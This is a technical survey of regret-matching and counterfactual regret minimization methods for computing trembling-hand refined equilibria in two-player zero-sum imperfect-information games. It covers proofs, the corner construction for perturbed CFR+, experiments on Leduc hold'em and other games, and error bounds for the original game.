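Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, plays each action with probability proportional to its total regret and ignores actions whose total is negative. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. A player shows rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the probabilities for the next game are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then shows scissors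 and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

Regret matching+ differs in one detail, which Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, proposed: it resets every negative total to zero after each round. With r for the stored totals and [·]⁺ for the operation that replaces negative entries by zero, the method is

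q = r / Σr, then r ← [r + g − g·q]⁺.

When every total is zero, any distribution will do.

The reset helps when the best action changes. Suppose action 1's payoff is 1 higher than action 2's for a hundred rounds, and then action 2's is 1 higher. Regret matching starts at an even mix and plays only action 1 from the second round on. After round 100 its regret totals are 0.5 and −99.5, and it needs another hundred rounds, losing 1 in each, before the second total turns positive. Regret matching+ has totals of 0.5 and 0 after round 100. One round later they are 0.5 and 1, and it plays action 2 two times in three. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that regret matching+ has low regret even against a comparison strategy that switches actions a few times, and that regret matching does not.

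Both methods have the same guarantee against a fixed action. Here is the proof for regret matching+. Let φ be the vector with entries gᵢ − g·q. The average of φ under q is zero, and r is a multiple of q, so φ is perpendicular to r. By Pythagoras, adding φ to r raises the squared length of r by the squared length of φ, and resetting negative entries to zero cannot increase the length. If the payoffs within a round differ by at most L, the squared length of φ is at most nL². After T rounds the length of r is therefore at most L√(nT). No regret exceeds the corresponding entry of r, so the average external regret is at most L√n/√T.

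### Why the averages approach an equilibrium

Now let two players use regret minimizers against each other in a zero-sum game. In round t they play xₜ and yₜ, and player 1 pays player 2 xₜᵀAyₜ. Looking back, player 1 regrets not having played the best single strategy against all of player 2's choices, and likewise for player 2:

Reg₁ = Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − min over x̂ of Σₜ x̂ᵀAyₜ

Reg₂ = max over ŷ of Σₜ xₜᵀAŷ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ

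When we add the two lines, the actual payments cancel. Since the payment is linear in each strategy, the sums over t turn into T times the payment against an average strategy. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

(Reg₁ + Reg₂)/T = max over ŷ of x̄ᵀAŷ − min over x̂ of x̂ᵀAȳ = gap(x̄, ȳ).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' average regrets. This relation is old, and textbooks usually give it as an inequality, but Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) state it as an equality in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies therefore have a Nash gap of at most 2ε.

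The result applies only to the average strategies. Suppose the players in matching pennies cycle through heads–heads, tails–heads, tails–tails and heads–tails, listing player 1's choice first. Each pair has a Nash gap of 2, the largest possible in that game. Over the cycle, each player shows each side half the time, so the average strategies have a gap of zero.

The argument requires only linear payoffs and convex strategy sets, so it still holds when x̂ and ŷ are restricted to strategies that satisfy the tremble constraints. The average strategies also satisfy these constraints, because x(LS) ≥ ξ·x(L) is a linear condition. If both players keep their regret low against every strategy that satisfies the constraints, their average strategies form a δ-approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game, where δ is the sum of their average regrets.

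In a game with several moves, the program must average the sequence weights, not the action probabilities. Suppose a player plays L with probability 0.9 in one round and always follows it with S, then plays L with probability 0.1 in the next round and always follows it with T. The average weights are x(L) = 0.5 and x(LS) = 0.45, so the average strategy plays S after L with probability 0.9. Averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5 instead, and the argument above would not apply to the resulting strategy.

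### One regret minimizer per information set

Regret matching over whole pure strategies would need one total for each strategy, and the number of strategies grows exponentially. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that a program can keep totals for single actions instead. Their method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), runs a separate regret minimizer at every information set.

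Each of these small minimizers needs payoffs for its own actions. Fix the opponent's current strategy and let g be the resulting vector of payoffs on the player's sequences, which already includes the probabilities of the chance moves and of the opponent's moves. At an information set j with current probabilities qⱼ, the value of action a is

vⱼ(a) = g_a + the sum of V_k over the information sets k directly after a, where V_k = Σ_b q_k(b)·v_k(b).

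The program computes these values in one pass from the bottom of the tree to the top. The pass is similar to the one for the smoothed best response, but each information set sends up the average value of its current play instead of a softmax value. Zinkevich and colleagues called vⱼ(a) a counterfactual value because it is calculated as if the player had tried to reach j, so it includes the opponent's and chance's probabilities of leading there but not the player's own.

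These values split the difference between any strategy x̂ and the current strategy x into local pieces:

x̂ᵀg − xᵀg = Σⱼ x̂_p · Σ_a (q̂ⱼ(a) − qⱼ(a))·vⱼ(a).

Here x̂_p is the weight that x̂ gives to the sequence leading to j, and q̂ⱼ is what x̂ plays there. In the earlier example, a player chooses L or R and, after L, chooses S or T, with payoffs of 0.5 for R, 1 for LS and 0 for LT. If the current strategy is an even mix at both points, the lower information set has a value of 0.5, so L and R look equally good and the first decision has no regret. The strategy "L, then S" earns 1 instead of 0.5, and all of this gain comes from the lower information set, where S is worth 0.5 more than the current mix. Once the lower minimizer has moved to S, L is worth 1 and the upper minimizer moves to L.

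To get from the identity to a regret bound, sum it over all rounds. The comparison strategy x̂ stays the same, so each x̂_p is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive parts of the local regrets. With regret matching at each information set, the average overall regret of player 1 is at most

γ·|I₁|·√(max |A(I)|) / √T,

where γ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game, |I₁| is the number of player 1's information sets, and max |A(I)| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

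Earlier methods of this kind had to project onto the whole strategy polytope in every round. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided that step and solved a simplified version of limit Texas hold'em with 1.6 trillion states, about a hundred times more than anyone had managed before. Their program sampled the cards, so it visited only 18,496 of those states in each round.

CFR+ is the variant that later solved the full game of two-player limit Texas hold'em. It uses regret matching+, updates the players alternately, and weights round t in proportion to t in the average. The first hundred of a thousand rounds then make up 1 percent of the average instead of 10. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ keeps the 1/√T guarantee with these weights. Their proof does not cover plain CFR, which converged more slowly with the same weights. In practice, CFR+ converges much faster than its bound guarantees.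 *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that it beats even a 1/T rate on many games, but does relatively poorly where some actions are very bad mistakes.

### Random moves without a theorem

Trembles were suggested for CFR before the two papers of 2017. In their tutorial, Neller and Lanctot noticed that a CFR program for a bluffing dice game sometimes chose a claim that gave the opponent no chance to make a mistake, when an equally safe claim would have. They suggested that each player make a random move with a small probability, such as one in a thousand, and otherwise learn as usual. A program could also multiply this probability by 0.9999 after every round. They left open how much of the effect would remain as the errors became rarer.

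If the error probability starts at 0.001 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 each round, the error probabilities over an infinite run add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.9999) = 10. An information set that the players reach only through such an error therefore receives at most the equivalent of ten full rounds of payoffs, which may not be enough to find good play there.

Farina and colleagues note that the tutorial has no result on which refinement, if any, the method would approach. The tutorial refers to Miltersen and Sørensen's work on quasi-perfect equilibrium, but the method's random moves also occur at the player's own later decisions, which fits an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) better. Farina and colleagues kept the tremble fixed and proved convergence in the perturbed game.

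### Corners as actions

The local identity shows that, for CFR in a perturbed game, each information set needs only a regret minimizer that picks permitted distributions and has low regret against all other permitted ones. This is because a comparison strategy within the trembles can play any permitted distribution at one information set regardless of what it plays at the others.

The permitted distributions at an information set form a polytope, and Farina and colleagues built a regret minimizer for it by treating its corners b₁, …, bₙ as the actions. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of these corners. The method runs regret matching+ with g·bᵢ as the payoff of corner bᵢ, and plays the average of the corners with the resulting weights. A linear payoff is always highest at some corner, so low regret against the corners implies low regret against the whole polytope. The earlier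 bound carries over with the number of corners in place of the number of actions.

This method works for any linear constraints on the probabilities at one information set. For example, it can solve a game against an opponent who is known to fold at least 30 percent of the time in some situation. The amount of computation depends on the number of corners, which can be very large. If there are 20 actions and none may have a probability above one tenth, each corner plays ten of the actions with probability one tenth each, which gives 184,756 corners.

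Trembles are a favorable case because they leave the number of corners unchanged. Let pᵢ be the minimum probability of action i, and let τ = 1 − Σpᵢ be the probability that remains free. The corners are

bᵢ = τeᵢ + p,

where eᵢ plays action i for certain. At corner i, every action gets its minimum and action i gets all the rest. These are enough, because the stretching that Kroer and colleagues used for the entropy, now with a separate minimum for each action, turns any permitted q into an ordinary distribution z with q = p + τz = Σ zᵢbᵢ.

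Regret matching+ on the corners sets z = [r]⁺/Σ[r]⁺, so the player plays

q = p + τ·[r]⁺ / Σ[r]⁺.

Suppose there are three actions, each with a tremble of 0.05, and the stored regrets are 3, 1 and 0. Then τ is 0.85 and z is (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the strategy is (0.6875, 0.2625, 0.05).

The regrets must refer to the corners, but a program usually has the values of the pure actions, and evaluating mixtures would take longer. Linearity gives one from the other. With φᵢ = gᵢ − g·q as before,

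g·bᵢ − g·q = τgᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ − g·q = τφᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼφⱼ,

since τ and the pⱼ add up to one. The update is therefore

r ← [r + τφ + (p·φ)]⁺,

where the number p·φ is added to every entry. Suppose the payoffs in the example are 1, 0 and −1. The strategy earns 0.6375, so φ is (0.3625, −0.6375, −1.6375) and p·φ is about −0.096. The regrets change by 0.2125, −0.6375 and −1.4875, and after the reset they are 3.2125, 0.3625 and 0. In the next round the player uses (0.814, 0.136, 0.05).

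Leaving out the correction leads to the wrong strategy. Suppose the payoffs are 1, 0.9 and −10 in every round, again with a tremble of 0.05. The best permitted strategy is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), which has an expected payoff of 0.445 because the third action must sometimes be played. Action 2 alone has a payoff of 0.9, so its raw regret is 0.455 per round, even though moving probability from action 1 to action 2 would lower the payoff. A program that stored raw regrets and added the trembles only when it played would settle near 51 percent for action 1 and 44 percent for action 2. The corner regret of action 2 at the best strategy is −0.085, so the correct update soon reduces the action's probability to its minimum.

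Because q = p + τz, the corner regret also equals τ(gᵢ − g·z), which is τ times the ordinary regret measured against z, the part of the play that the player controls. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) later generalized this in *Regret Circuits*. Any regret minimizer for a convex set also yields one for the image of that set under an affine map, if it receives the payoffs pulled back through the map. The perturbed simplex is an affine image of the ordinary simplex, so any other regret minimizer for the simplex could replace regret matching+.

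### The whole algorithm

For each player, a round of the perturbed CFR+ proceeds as follows.

1. At each information set, compute q from the stored regrets by the rule above.
2. Go through the tree from the bottom up and compute the value of each action against the opponent's current strategy, using the perturbed q at every later information set.
3. Update the stored regrets with the corrected formula.
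4. Add the current sequence weights to the running average.

In the second step, a player's own later trembles reduce the value of earlier actions. In the example with actions L, R, S and T and a tremble of 0.05, L is worth at most 0.95, because the player will play T after it one time in twenty. Players therefore avoid positions where their own trembles would greatly reduce their payoff, as an EFPE requires.

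The trembles also keep regrets changing throughout the tree. In ordinary CFR, when the opponent stops playing toward an information set, its payoffs become zero and its regrets stop changing. In the perturbed game its payoffs may be tiny, but they never vanish entirely. Small payoffs are not a problem in themselves, because regret matching gives the same strategy when all payoffs shrink by the same factor, a property Zhang and colleagues call scale invariance. They become a problem when the probability of reaching the information set falls during the run. If one early round at full probability leaves a misleading regret of 1, outweighing it at a probability of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand rounds.

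### The guarantee, and how it compares with smoothing

For trembles the number of corners is the number of actions, and the payoffs at the corners lie within the range of the original payoffs. Farina and colleagues therefore obtained exactly the bound of ordinary CFR for player 1's average regret in the perturbed game:

γ·|I₁|·√(max |A(I)|) / √T.

This bound, like the one for the excessive gap technique, does not depend on the size of the tremble, but it shrinks more slowly as T grows. In Kuhn poker the payoffs run from −2 to 2, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. Each player's average regret is then at most 34/√T and the gap at most 68/√T, so a guaranteed gap of 0.01 chips takes about 46 million rounds. The smoothing bound for the same game was 4,700 iterations, or 19,000 with the omitted factor.

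These numbers are a poor guide to actual running times. The CFR bound uses the full payoff range γ at every information set, although the values there are scaled down by the chance of being dealt those cards. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound for poker that does not grow when the program distinguishes more hands. In the 2017 experiments on Leduc hold'em, perturbed CFR+ converged about as fast as ordinary CFR+ until the trembles prevented further progress.

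Some regret minimization methods avoid the slower rate, but for a long time no version of regret matching did. Even predictive regret matching+, the strongest variant on most benchmarks, can converge as slowly as 1/√T on a game with three actions per player. Its regret vector, whose length acts like an inverse step size, can shrink, and its strategies then change too sharply for the opponent to predict. Zhang and colleagues modified the method so that this length never decreases and proved that it converges at a rate of 1/T with no parameters to tune. Their proof covers matrix games, and it extends to CFR when the game has an equilibrium that plays every action with positive probability. Equilibria of perturbed games have this property by construction, so the extension may well apply to perturbed games, probably with a constant that grows as the tremble shrinks.

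All these bounds apply to the average strategy, and storing it takes a second table as large as the table of regrets. Tammelin observed that the current strategy of CFR+ often comes close to an equilibrium without averaging, but his report contains no proof. More recently, researchers have looked for methods whose current strategies provably converge. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) derives a convergence rate for the current strategy of a regret-matching method in matrix games.

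### Constraints across several decisions

The 2017 construction requires that the player's options at each information set not depend on choices made at others. Many useful constraints violate this. For example, a poker player might limit bluffs to a tenth of all hands, which links the information sets for different hands. The perturbed game behind quasi-perfect equilibrium has the same difficulty because it puts bounds on whole sequences. If x(LS) must be at least 0.01, then S needs a probability of at least 0.01 when the player always plays L, but at least 0.1 when the player plays L one time in ten.

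In *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019) handle such constraints while keeping CFR's local updates. They write each constraint as f(x) ≤ 0, where f is a convex function of the sequence weights, and penalize violations using a multiplier λ. The player runs ordinary CFR on payoffs reduced by λ times the gradient of f. After each round, λ rises in proportion to the violation, or falls if the constraint has slack, staying between zero and a cap β. After T rounds, both the player's loss from suboptimal play and the violation shrink like 1/√T if β exceeds the optimal λ. With a lower cap, a violation of up to the payoff range divided by β may remain.

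They tested the method on a game in which a patroller tries to catch an evader crossing a grid and must be back at base by the end, with only a small permitted probability of failing to return. After 100,000 rounds on a 16 by 8 grid, the probability of failing to return was within 0.001 of the limit, and the exploitability was within 0.001 of the exact solution from a linear program. On a 20 by 10 grid, the linear program took more than ten times as long as CFR with a high-precision target.

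Such strategies satisfy the constraints only approximately. In *Regret Circuits*, Farina and colleagues gave a second construction, which projects each strategy back onto the permitted set. It was the first method built from local regret minimizers to satisfy constraints of this kind exactly, but each projection must handle the whole strategy at once. Exactness is especially important for trembles. A patroller who misses the base with probability 0.101 instead of 0.1 has barely violated the constraint, but an error of 0.001 in a tremble of 0.001 can reduce an action's probability to zero and leave the play after it as arbitrary as in any Nash equilibrium.

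## Do the computed strategies play better when someone errs?

The iteration bounds for smoothing and regret minimization apply to the perturbed game as a whole, and we can infer little from them about play after one particular mistake. Kroer et al. (2017) and Farina et al. (2017) both examined such play in Leduc hold'em, whose deck holds two cards of each rank. Each player antes one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a community card, and a second round of betting follows. A player whose card matches the community card wins the pot. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. Each player has 144 information sets with three ranks and 390 with five, few enough for a program to check them all.

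Kroer and colleagues ran the excessive gap technique (EGT) on the five-rank game, and Farina and colleagues ran perturbed CFR+ on both sizes. Both groups tried trembles of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 and compared the results with EGT and CFR+ without trembles. Kroer and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by trying five values for 20 iterations on the game without trembles, so they did not tune it for the perturbed runs.

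### Information-set regret

Both groups reported two measures. One was the Nash gap in the full game, where a deviating player may ignore the trembles. The other was the largest information-set regret, which is what a player could gain by best-responding from an information set onward, given that play has arrived there. In the notation of counterfactual values, the regret at information set j is

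R(j) = (V*ⱼ − Vⱼ) / πⱼ.

Vⱼ is the value of j under the player's current strategy, and V*ⱼ is its value if the player best-responds at j and at every later information set. πⱼ is the total probability that chance and the opponent lead play to j. Dividing by πⱼ applies Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of reaching each node into the probability of being at that node given that play has reached j.

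The Nash gap weights a mistake by how often play reaches it, while information-set regret counts it in full. In Guess-the-Ace, Gambit's equilibrium has a Nash gap of zero but an information-set regret of about $962, the difference between what the two answers earn on average. In the stop/leave game, the regret at player 2's decision is 5·y(leave), which is 5 for the equilibrium "stop, leave" and 5ξ for the equilibrium of the perturbed game.

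If the opponent never leads play to j, the formula gives 0/0. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* by giving the unperturbed methods a tremble of 10⁻¹⁵ when computing the measure.

### The Leduc experiments

The trembles hardly slowed either method until the Nash gap reached a floor that depended on the tremble. While the gap is large, the forced mistakes add little to it compared with the errors the algorithm is still correcting. The floor appears because the perturbed equilibrium contains forced mistakes, which an opponent who doesn't tremble can exploit. In the stop/leave game, the perturbed equilibrium has x(go) = ξ, so its gap in the full game is 5ξ, which further iterations cannot reduce.

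Information-set regret separated the methods much more clearly. In the five-rank game, CFR+ and EGT without trembles had a largest regret about 100 times that of the perturbed versions. In the three-rank game, EGT without trembles did as badly. CFR+ without trembles did somewhat better, but its largest regret was still more than ten times that of the better perturbed runs. The worst possible regret is 22 chips by Kroer and colleagues' count and 23 by Farina and colleagues', so the unperturbed methods also did poorly on an absolute scale.

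Trembles of 0.01 and 0.005 worked best in both papers, partly because of the rules of the game. Leduc usually has bets of two chips in the first round and four in the second, with one bet and one raise allowed per round. Suppose a player whose card matches the community card has put in 9 chips and faces the final raise. Calling wins 13 chips for certain and folding loses 9, so folding is 22 chips worse. A tremble of ξ forces the player to fold here with probability ξ, so every strategy it allows has a largest regret of at least 22ξ.

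A small tremble lowers this floor but makes some information sets very rare. If the opponent must make two mistakes for play to reach an information set, the probability of reaching it is at most ξ². The table shows both effects.

| Tremble | Regret from the forced fold (chips) | Highest chance of two given mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
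| 0.005 | 0.11 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With trembles of 0.05 and 0.1, the regret fell quickly and then levelled off at a high value, because the players had to make serious mistakes too often. With a tremble of 0.001, it was still falling slowly at the information sets that play rarely reaches. An error worth one chip after two mistakes adds at most a millionth of a chip to the gap at a tremble of 0.001, compared with a ten-thousandth at 0.01. An algorithm whose gap falls like 1/T may therefore need a hundred times as many iterations at the smaller tremble before the gap alone is small enough to rule out the error.

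Once the Nash gap of a perturbed run stops falling, the user has to choose between a smaller gap and better play at rare information sets. Both papers suggest shrinking the tremble during the run but leave open how to do it.

Ren and colleagues repeated these measurements with a newer regret-matching method on Leduc and three other games. In Goofspiel, players bid their cards for a series of prize cards, and in Liar's dice they make claims about hidden dice. Kuhn poker was the smallest game, and Liar's dice with six-sided dice was the largest, with 147,420 leaves. A tremble of 0.1 again reduced information-set regret fast but left a large Nash gap. A tremble of 0.001 was slow, and in Goofspiel with three cards it did not reduce the regret at all. A tremble of 0.01 was the best of the three.

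They also report that the older perturbed methods struggled to reduce regret in every game except Kuhn poker, but they ran those methods only with a tremble of 0.001, which the 2017 papers had already found too slow. They also measure regret slightly differently. Their measure compares single actions while holding the player's later decisions fixed, whereas the 2017 measure lets the player improve all later decisions too. In the earlier example where a player mixes evenly over L and R and over S and T, the first decision has a regret of 0.5 by the 2017 measure and 0 by the newer one.

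Information-set regret is measured at each decision against the opponent's computed strategy, so it can be low even for strategies far from any perfect equilibrium. It also does not measure winnings. Neither of the 2017 papers tested its strategies against an opponent who errs, and neither did Ren and colleagues.

### Winnings against imperfect opponents

Three years before the two papers, *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) computed four equilibria for each of several small games and measured how much each won against weaker players. The first was whatever equilibrium the ordinary sequence-form linear program returned. The second was an undominated equilibrium, in which no player's strategy could be replaced by one that always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The third was a quasi-perfect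 equilibrium (QPE), and the fourth was a normal-form proper equilibrium, which also assumes that players make more damaging mistakes much less often than less damaging ones.

The experiments used three kinds of game: Leduc with three ranks, Goofspiel with four cards in which the players learn only who won each bid, and random games in which each player moves three times with three actions at each move. Some opponents came from two algorithms that the researchers stopped before convergence, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by playing out many games. Others followed quantal response equilibrium, a model of human error in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Its parameter λ runs from 0, where the opponent plays at random, to large values, where play is nearly perfect.

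For every opponent, they also used two linear programs to calculate the most and the least that any Nash strategy could win. The first finds the value of the game. The second considers only strategies that guarantee this value and picks the one that earns the most, or the least, against that opponent. Using a uniformly random opponent in the second program gives the undominated equilibrium.

The best and worst Nash strategies won substantially different amounts. The refined equilibria won more than the worst one and usually came close to the best one, even though only the best one was fitted to the opponent. In Leduc they also won more than the equilibrium that the ordinary linear program returned. The refinements' winnings differed very little from each other. In Leduc the largest difference between any two of them was 0.03 chips per game against the quantal response opponents, 0.008 against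 tree search and 0.00006 against CFR. Čermák and colleagues concluded that a dramatically better refinement probably does not exist, and that the undominated equilibrium, which is the easiest to compute, is good enough for many applications.

How much the choice of Nash strategy mattered depended on the opponent. Against the CFR opponents in Leduc, the best and worst Nash strategies were less than a hundredth of a chip apart, because an opponent close to equilibrium makes few mistakes worth exploiting. The undominated equilibrium did best against nearly random opponents, which resemble the opponent in its linear program. As λ grew, the QPE and the proper equilibrium overtook it. In Goofspiel, tree search usually found the right actions but mixed them in the wrong proportions. None of the refinements models this kind of error, and they fell a little further behind the best Nash strategy in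 that game.

Refinements matter because a player who notices an opponent's mistake can have a separate decision to make after it. When Čermák and colleagues changed the random games so that neither player could observe anything about the other's moves, the best and worst Nash strategies earned the same.

In their 2018 paper on exact algorithms, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm objected to generalizing from these results. They said the test covered two small poker variants and two models of mistakes, but Čermák and colleagues tested more than that. Farina and colleagues' theoretical point, which does not depend on this description, is that an undominated equilibrium may still wait for the opponent to make a mistake. Few strategies in poker are dominated, since the opponent nearly always has a chance to make a mistake later.

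A small extension of the stop/leave game shows the problem. Player 1 should stop. If player 1 goes on by mistake, player 2 can take 5 or wait. If player 2 waits, player 1 can pay player 2 either nothing or 20. Waiting is not dominated, because it earns more than taking the 5 if player 1 errs again and pays 20. The linear program of Čermák and colleagues would choose waiting, since a random opponent pays 20 half the time, which gives waiting an average of 10. A QPE requires player 2 to take the 5, because a player who trembles only rarely will almost certainly pay nothing.

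Waiting wins more against an opponent who plays at random, but taking wins more against a competent opponent who has slipped once. The small differences in the 2014 experiments suggest that such situations were rare or had little effect on payoffs in those games, but the experiments do not establish that they are rare in large games. Čermák and colleagues repeated the comparison in slightly larger versions of Goofspiel and Leduc, with similar results, but there they could compute only the undominated and unrefined equilibria. They also did not test extensive-form perfect equilibria (EFPEs), the refinement that the 2017 methods approximate.

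*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares the equilibria that different iterative solvers happen to select. It fixes one player's strategy and tests it against opponents who fold or call too often by varying amounts. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which mixes its actions most evenly, did better than the alternative against all 25 kinds of faulty opponent and equally well against a perfect one. In two matrix games, where each player moves once, neither equilibrium was better overall. The one from CFR+ did better against 17 of the 25 opponents, and the one from a regularized learning method did better against the other 8. The choice of equilibrium mattered more in games with several moves and hidden information, but the effect was still modest in absolute terms. Selecting the highest-entropy equilibrium is different from selecting a trembling-hand refinement, so the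 test shows how much the choice can matter but not that trembles lead to the best equilibrium.

### Refinement during play

The largest measured gains come from subgame solving, where a program recomputes part of its strategy during a game. Kubíček and colleagues refined only the gadget game, which keeps the new strategy from being worse than the blueprint. The mistakes in their model differ from those in the earlier tests, because an opponent who enters the subgame may be making a mistake in the gadget game without making one in the real game.

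They studied two standard gadgets. In the resolving gadget, described earlier, the opponent chooses whether to enter the subgame, here after seeing their private information. In the max-margin gadget, the opponent must enter but may choose which private information to enter with. Its payoffs are measured relative to the blueprint, so the solution maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint.

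In the earlier variant of matching pennies, exploitability depends heavily on which solution is chosen. The game's value for player 1 is 0.5. The blueprint that forfeits half the time, which is an equilibrium of the resolving gadget, earns −0.5 if player 2 chooses tails, so its exploitability is 1. In the max-margin gadget's only solution, player 1 says heads three times in four and tails otherwise, and the exploitability is 0.25. If player 2 must enter in the resolving gadget with the same small probability after heads and after tails, forfeiting lowers player 1's payoff, so player 1 stops forfeiting. Any mix of heads and tails is still optimal, so the exploitability can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

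Kubíček and colleagues call the refined solution a gadget game sequential equilibrium. At the decisions the gadget adds, the opponent must play each action with probability at least ε times its probability under a prior, a fixed distribution that the program chooses. The solution is the limit as ε goes to zero. Only one decision on each path through the game has a tremble, so small probabilities never multiply as they do in an EFPE. They proved that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium does at least as well against each type of private information the opponent can hold at the start of the subgame. The search can therefore leave out unrefined equilibria without losing the best solution.

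The prior determines which refined equilibrium the program finds. A uniform prior gives equal weight to everything the opponent's private information could be. Kubíček and colleagues preferred a prior that weights each possibility by how often the blueprint would lead to it, with a minimum weight of 0.001 for actions that the blueprint never plays. DeepStack had used the same information, but only in the first iteration of its search, so its solutions did not generally converge to a refined equilibrium.

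Both standard solvers need only small changes. The linear program's objective gets an extra term of size ε. For CFR, Kubíček and colleagues used the 2017 method of Farina and colleagues, applying the corner construction only at the added decisions and setting the minimum probabilities to the prior scaled by ε.

The first experiment measured exploitability, so the opponent always played a best response. It used five-card Goofspiel, Leduc, and Liar's dice with one four-sided die per player. For each game the researchers prepared 25 blueprints by saving CFR's strategy at different stages of a run, and 20 more by drawing random probabilities at every information set. They solved every subgame that begins after a fixed number of moves or, in Leduc, after the community card. Each solution took 5,000 iterations with ε = 0.001. They compared both gadgets without a prior, with a uniform prior, and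 with the blueprint prior.

Adding a prior did not raise exploitability and often lowered it. The reductions of more than half mentioned earlier are relative to the equilibria that unmodified CFR and the linear program found. The gains were larger in the resolving gadget, which makes sense because the opponent can decline to enter the subgame there, and an unrefined solution may then do anything inside it. Without a prior, the max-margin gadget often did better than the resolving gadget, as earlier research had found, but the resolving gadget did better in Leduc once a prior was added. CFR needed more iterations to converge with a prior, but stopping it early gave results no worse than those without one.

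The researchers also compared these methods with unsafe solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved, and it can produce a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did about as well and avoids that risk.

The second experiment had the methods play each other in larger games, Goofspiel with seven cards and Liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player. These games are too large to solve to the end at every decision, so the program looked one move ahead and used a trained value function to estimate the rest, with 3,000 iterations per decision and ε = 0.02. The researchers trained ten value functions for each game and scored each method by its result against whichever other method did best against it. Unsafe solving did well in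 Goofspiel and the max-margin gadget did poorly, but the order of these two reversed in Liar's dice. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did well in both games.

These opponents were versions of the same program and were all trying to approximate an equilibrium, so the matches provide little evidence about human errors. Kubíček and colleagues leave for future work tests on full-size games such as Texas hold'em and dark chess, a form of chess in which players cannot see all of the opponent's pieces.

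Refinement also cannot help when the gadget game has only one equilibrium and that equilibrium is bad, because trembles select among the gadget's equilibria. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the blueprint always plays rock. The blueprint beats scissors every time, so a solution that must do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent choice must also beat scissors every time. It therefore has to play rock always, and an opponent who plays paper always beats it.

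## What does an approximate solution of the perturbed game guarantee about the original game?

Smoothing and regret minimization compute strategies that are nearly optimal in the perturbed game, where players must tremble, meaning they play every action with positive probability. Users want strategies that do well in the original game, which doesn't require trembles, including after mistakes. The 2017 papers give proven convergence rates for the perturbed game but only experimental results for the original game. Two guarantees about the original game still follow directly from the definitions, one for the Nash gap and one for play after a mistake.

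A pair (x, y) is a δ-approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game with tremble ξ if both strategies respect the trembles and neither player can gain more than δ by switching to another strategy that respects them. Since player 1 pays and player 2 receives, this means

x̂ᵀAy ≥ xᵀAy − δ and xᵀAŷ ≤ xᵀAy + δ

for all x̂ and ŷ within the trembles. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2024), in *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, use the same definition and call such a pair a δ-approximate ε-EFPE, with ε for the tremble. The name should not suggest that the pair lies near an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE), because the definition limits only what the players can gain. The bounds for the excessive gap technique (EGT) and for perturbed CFR+ limit the sum of the two players' gains, so each player's gain is at most that sum.

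### The Nash gap

The first derivation compares any strategy x̂ for player 1 in the original game with a trembling copy of it. At each information set, the copy plays a uniformly random action with probability nξ, where n is the number of actions there, and follows x̂ otherwise. Every action then has probability at least ξ, so the copy is a legal strategy in the perturbed game.

Now let x̂ and its copy play against the same y, with the same luck. The two games run identically until the copy trembles. If player 1 makes at most D moves on any path and has at most m actions at each, a tremble occurs with probability at most D·m·ξ. When it does, the payoff changes by at most Δ, the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game. The copy therefore does at most Δ·D·m·ξ worse than x̂. The copy itself gains at most δ over x, because it respects the trembles. Adding the two amounts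 gives the first guarantee:

gain from any deviation in the original game ≤ δ + Δ·D·m·ξ.

The same argument works for player 2, so the Nash gap in the original game is at most the gap in the perturbed game plus a loss from trembling of Δ·D·m·ξ for each player.

The bound on the tremble cost can be slightly smaller, with m − 1 in place of m, because some best response is always a pure strategy and a random action matches the intended one with probability 1/n. In the stop/leave game, Δ is 5 and each player has one move with two actions, so each player loses at most 0.05 from a tremble of 0.01. Player 1 loses almost that much, 0.0495, in the exact perturbed equilibrium.

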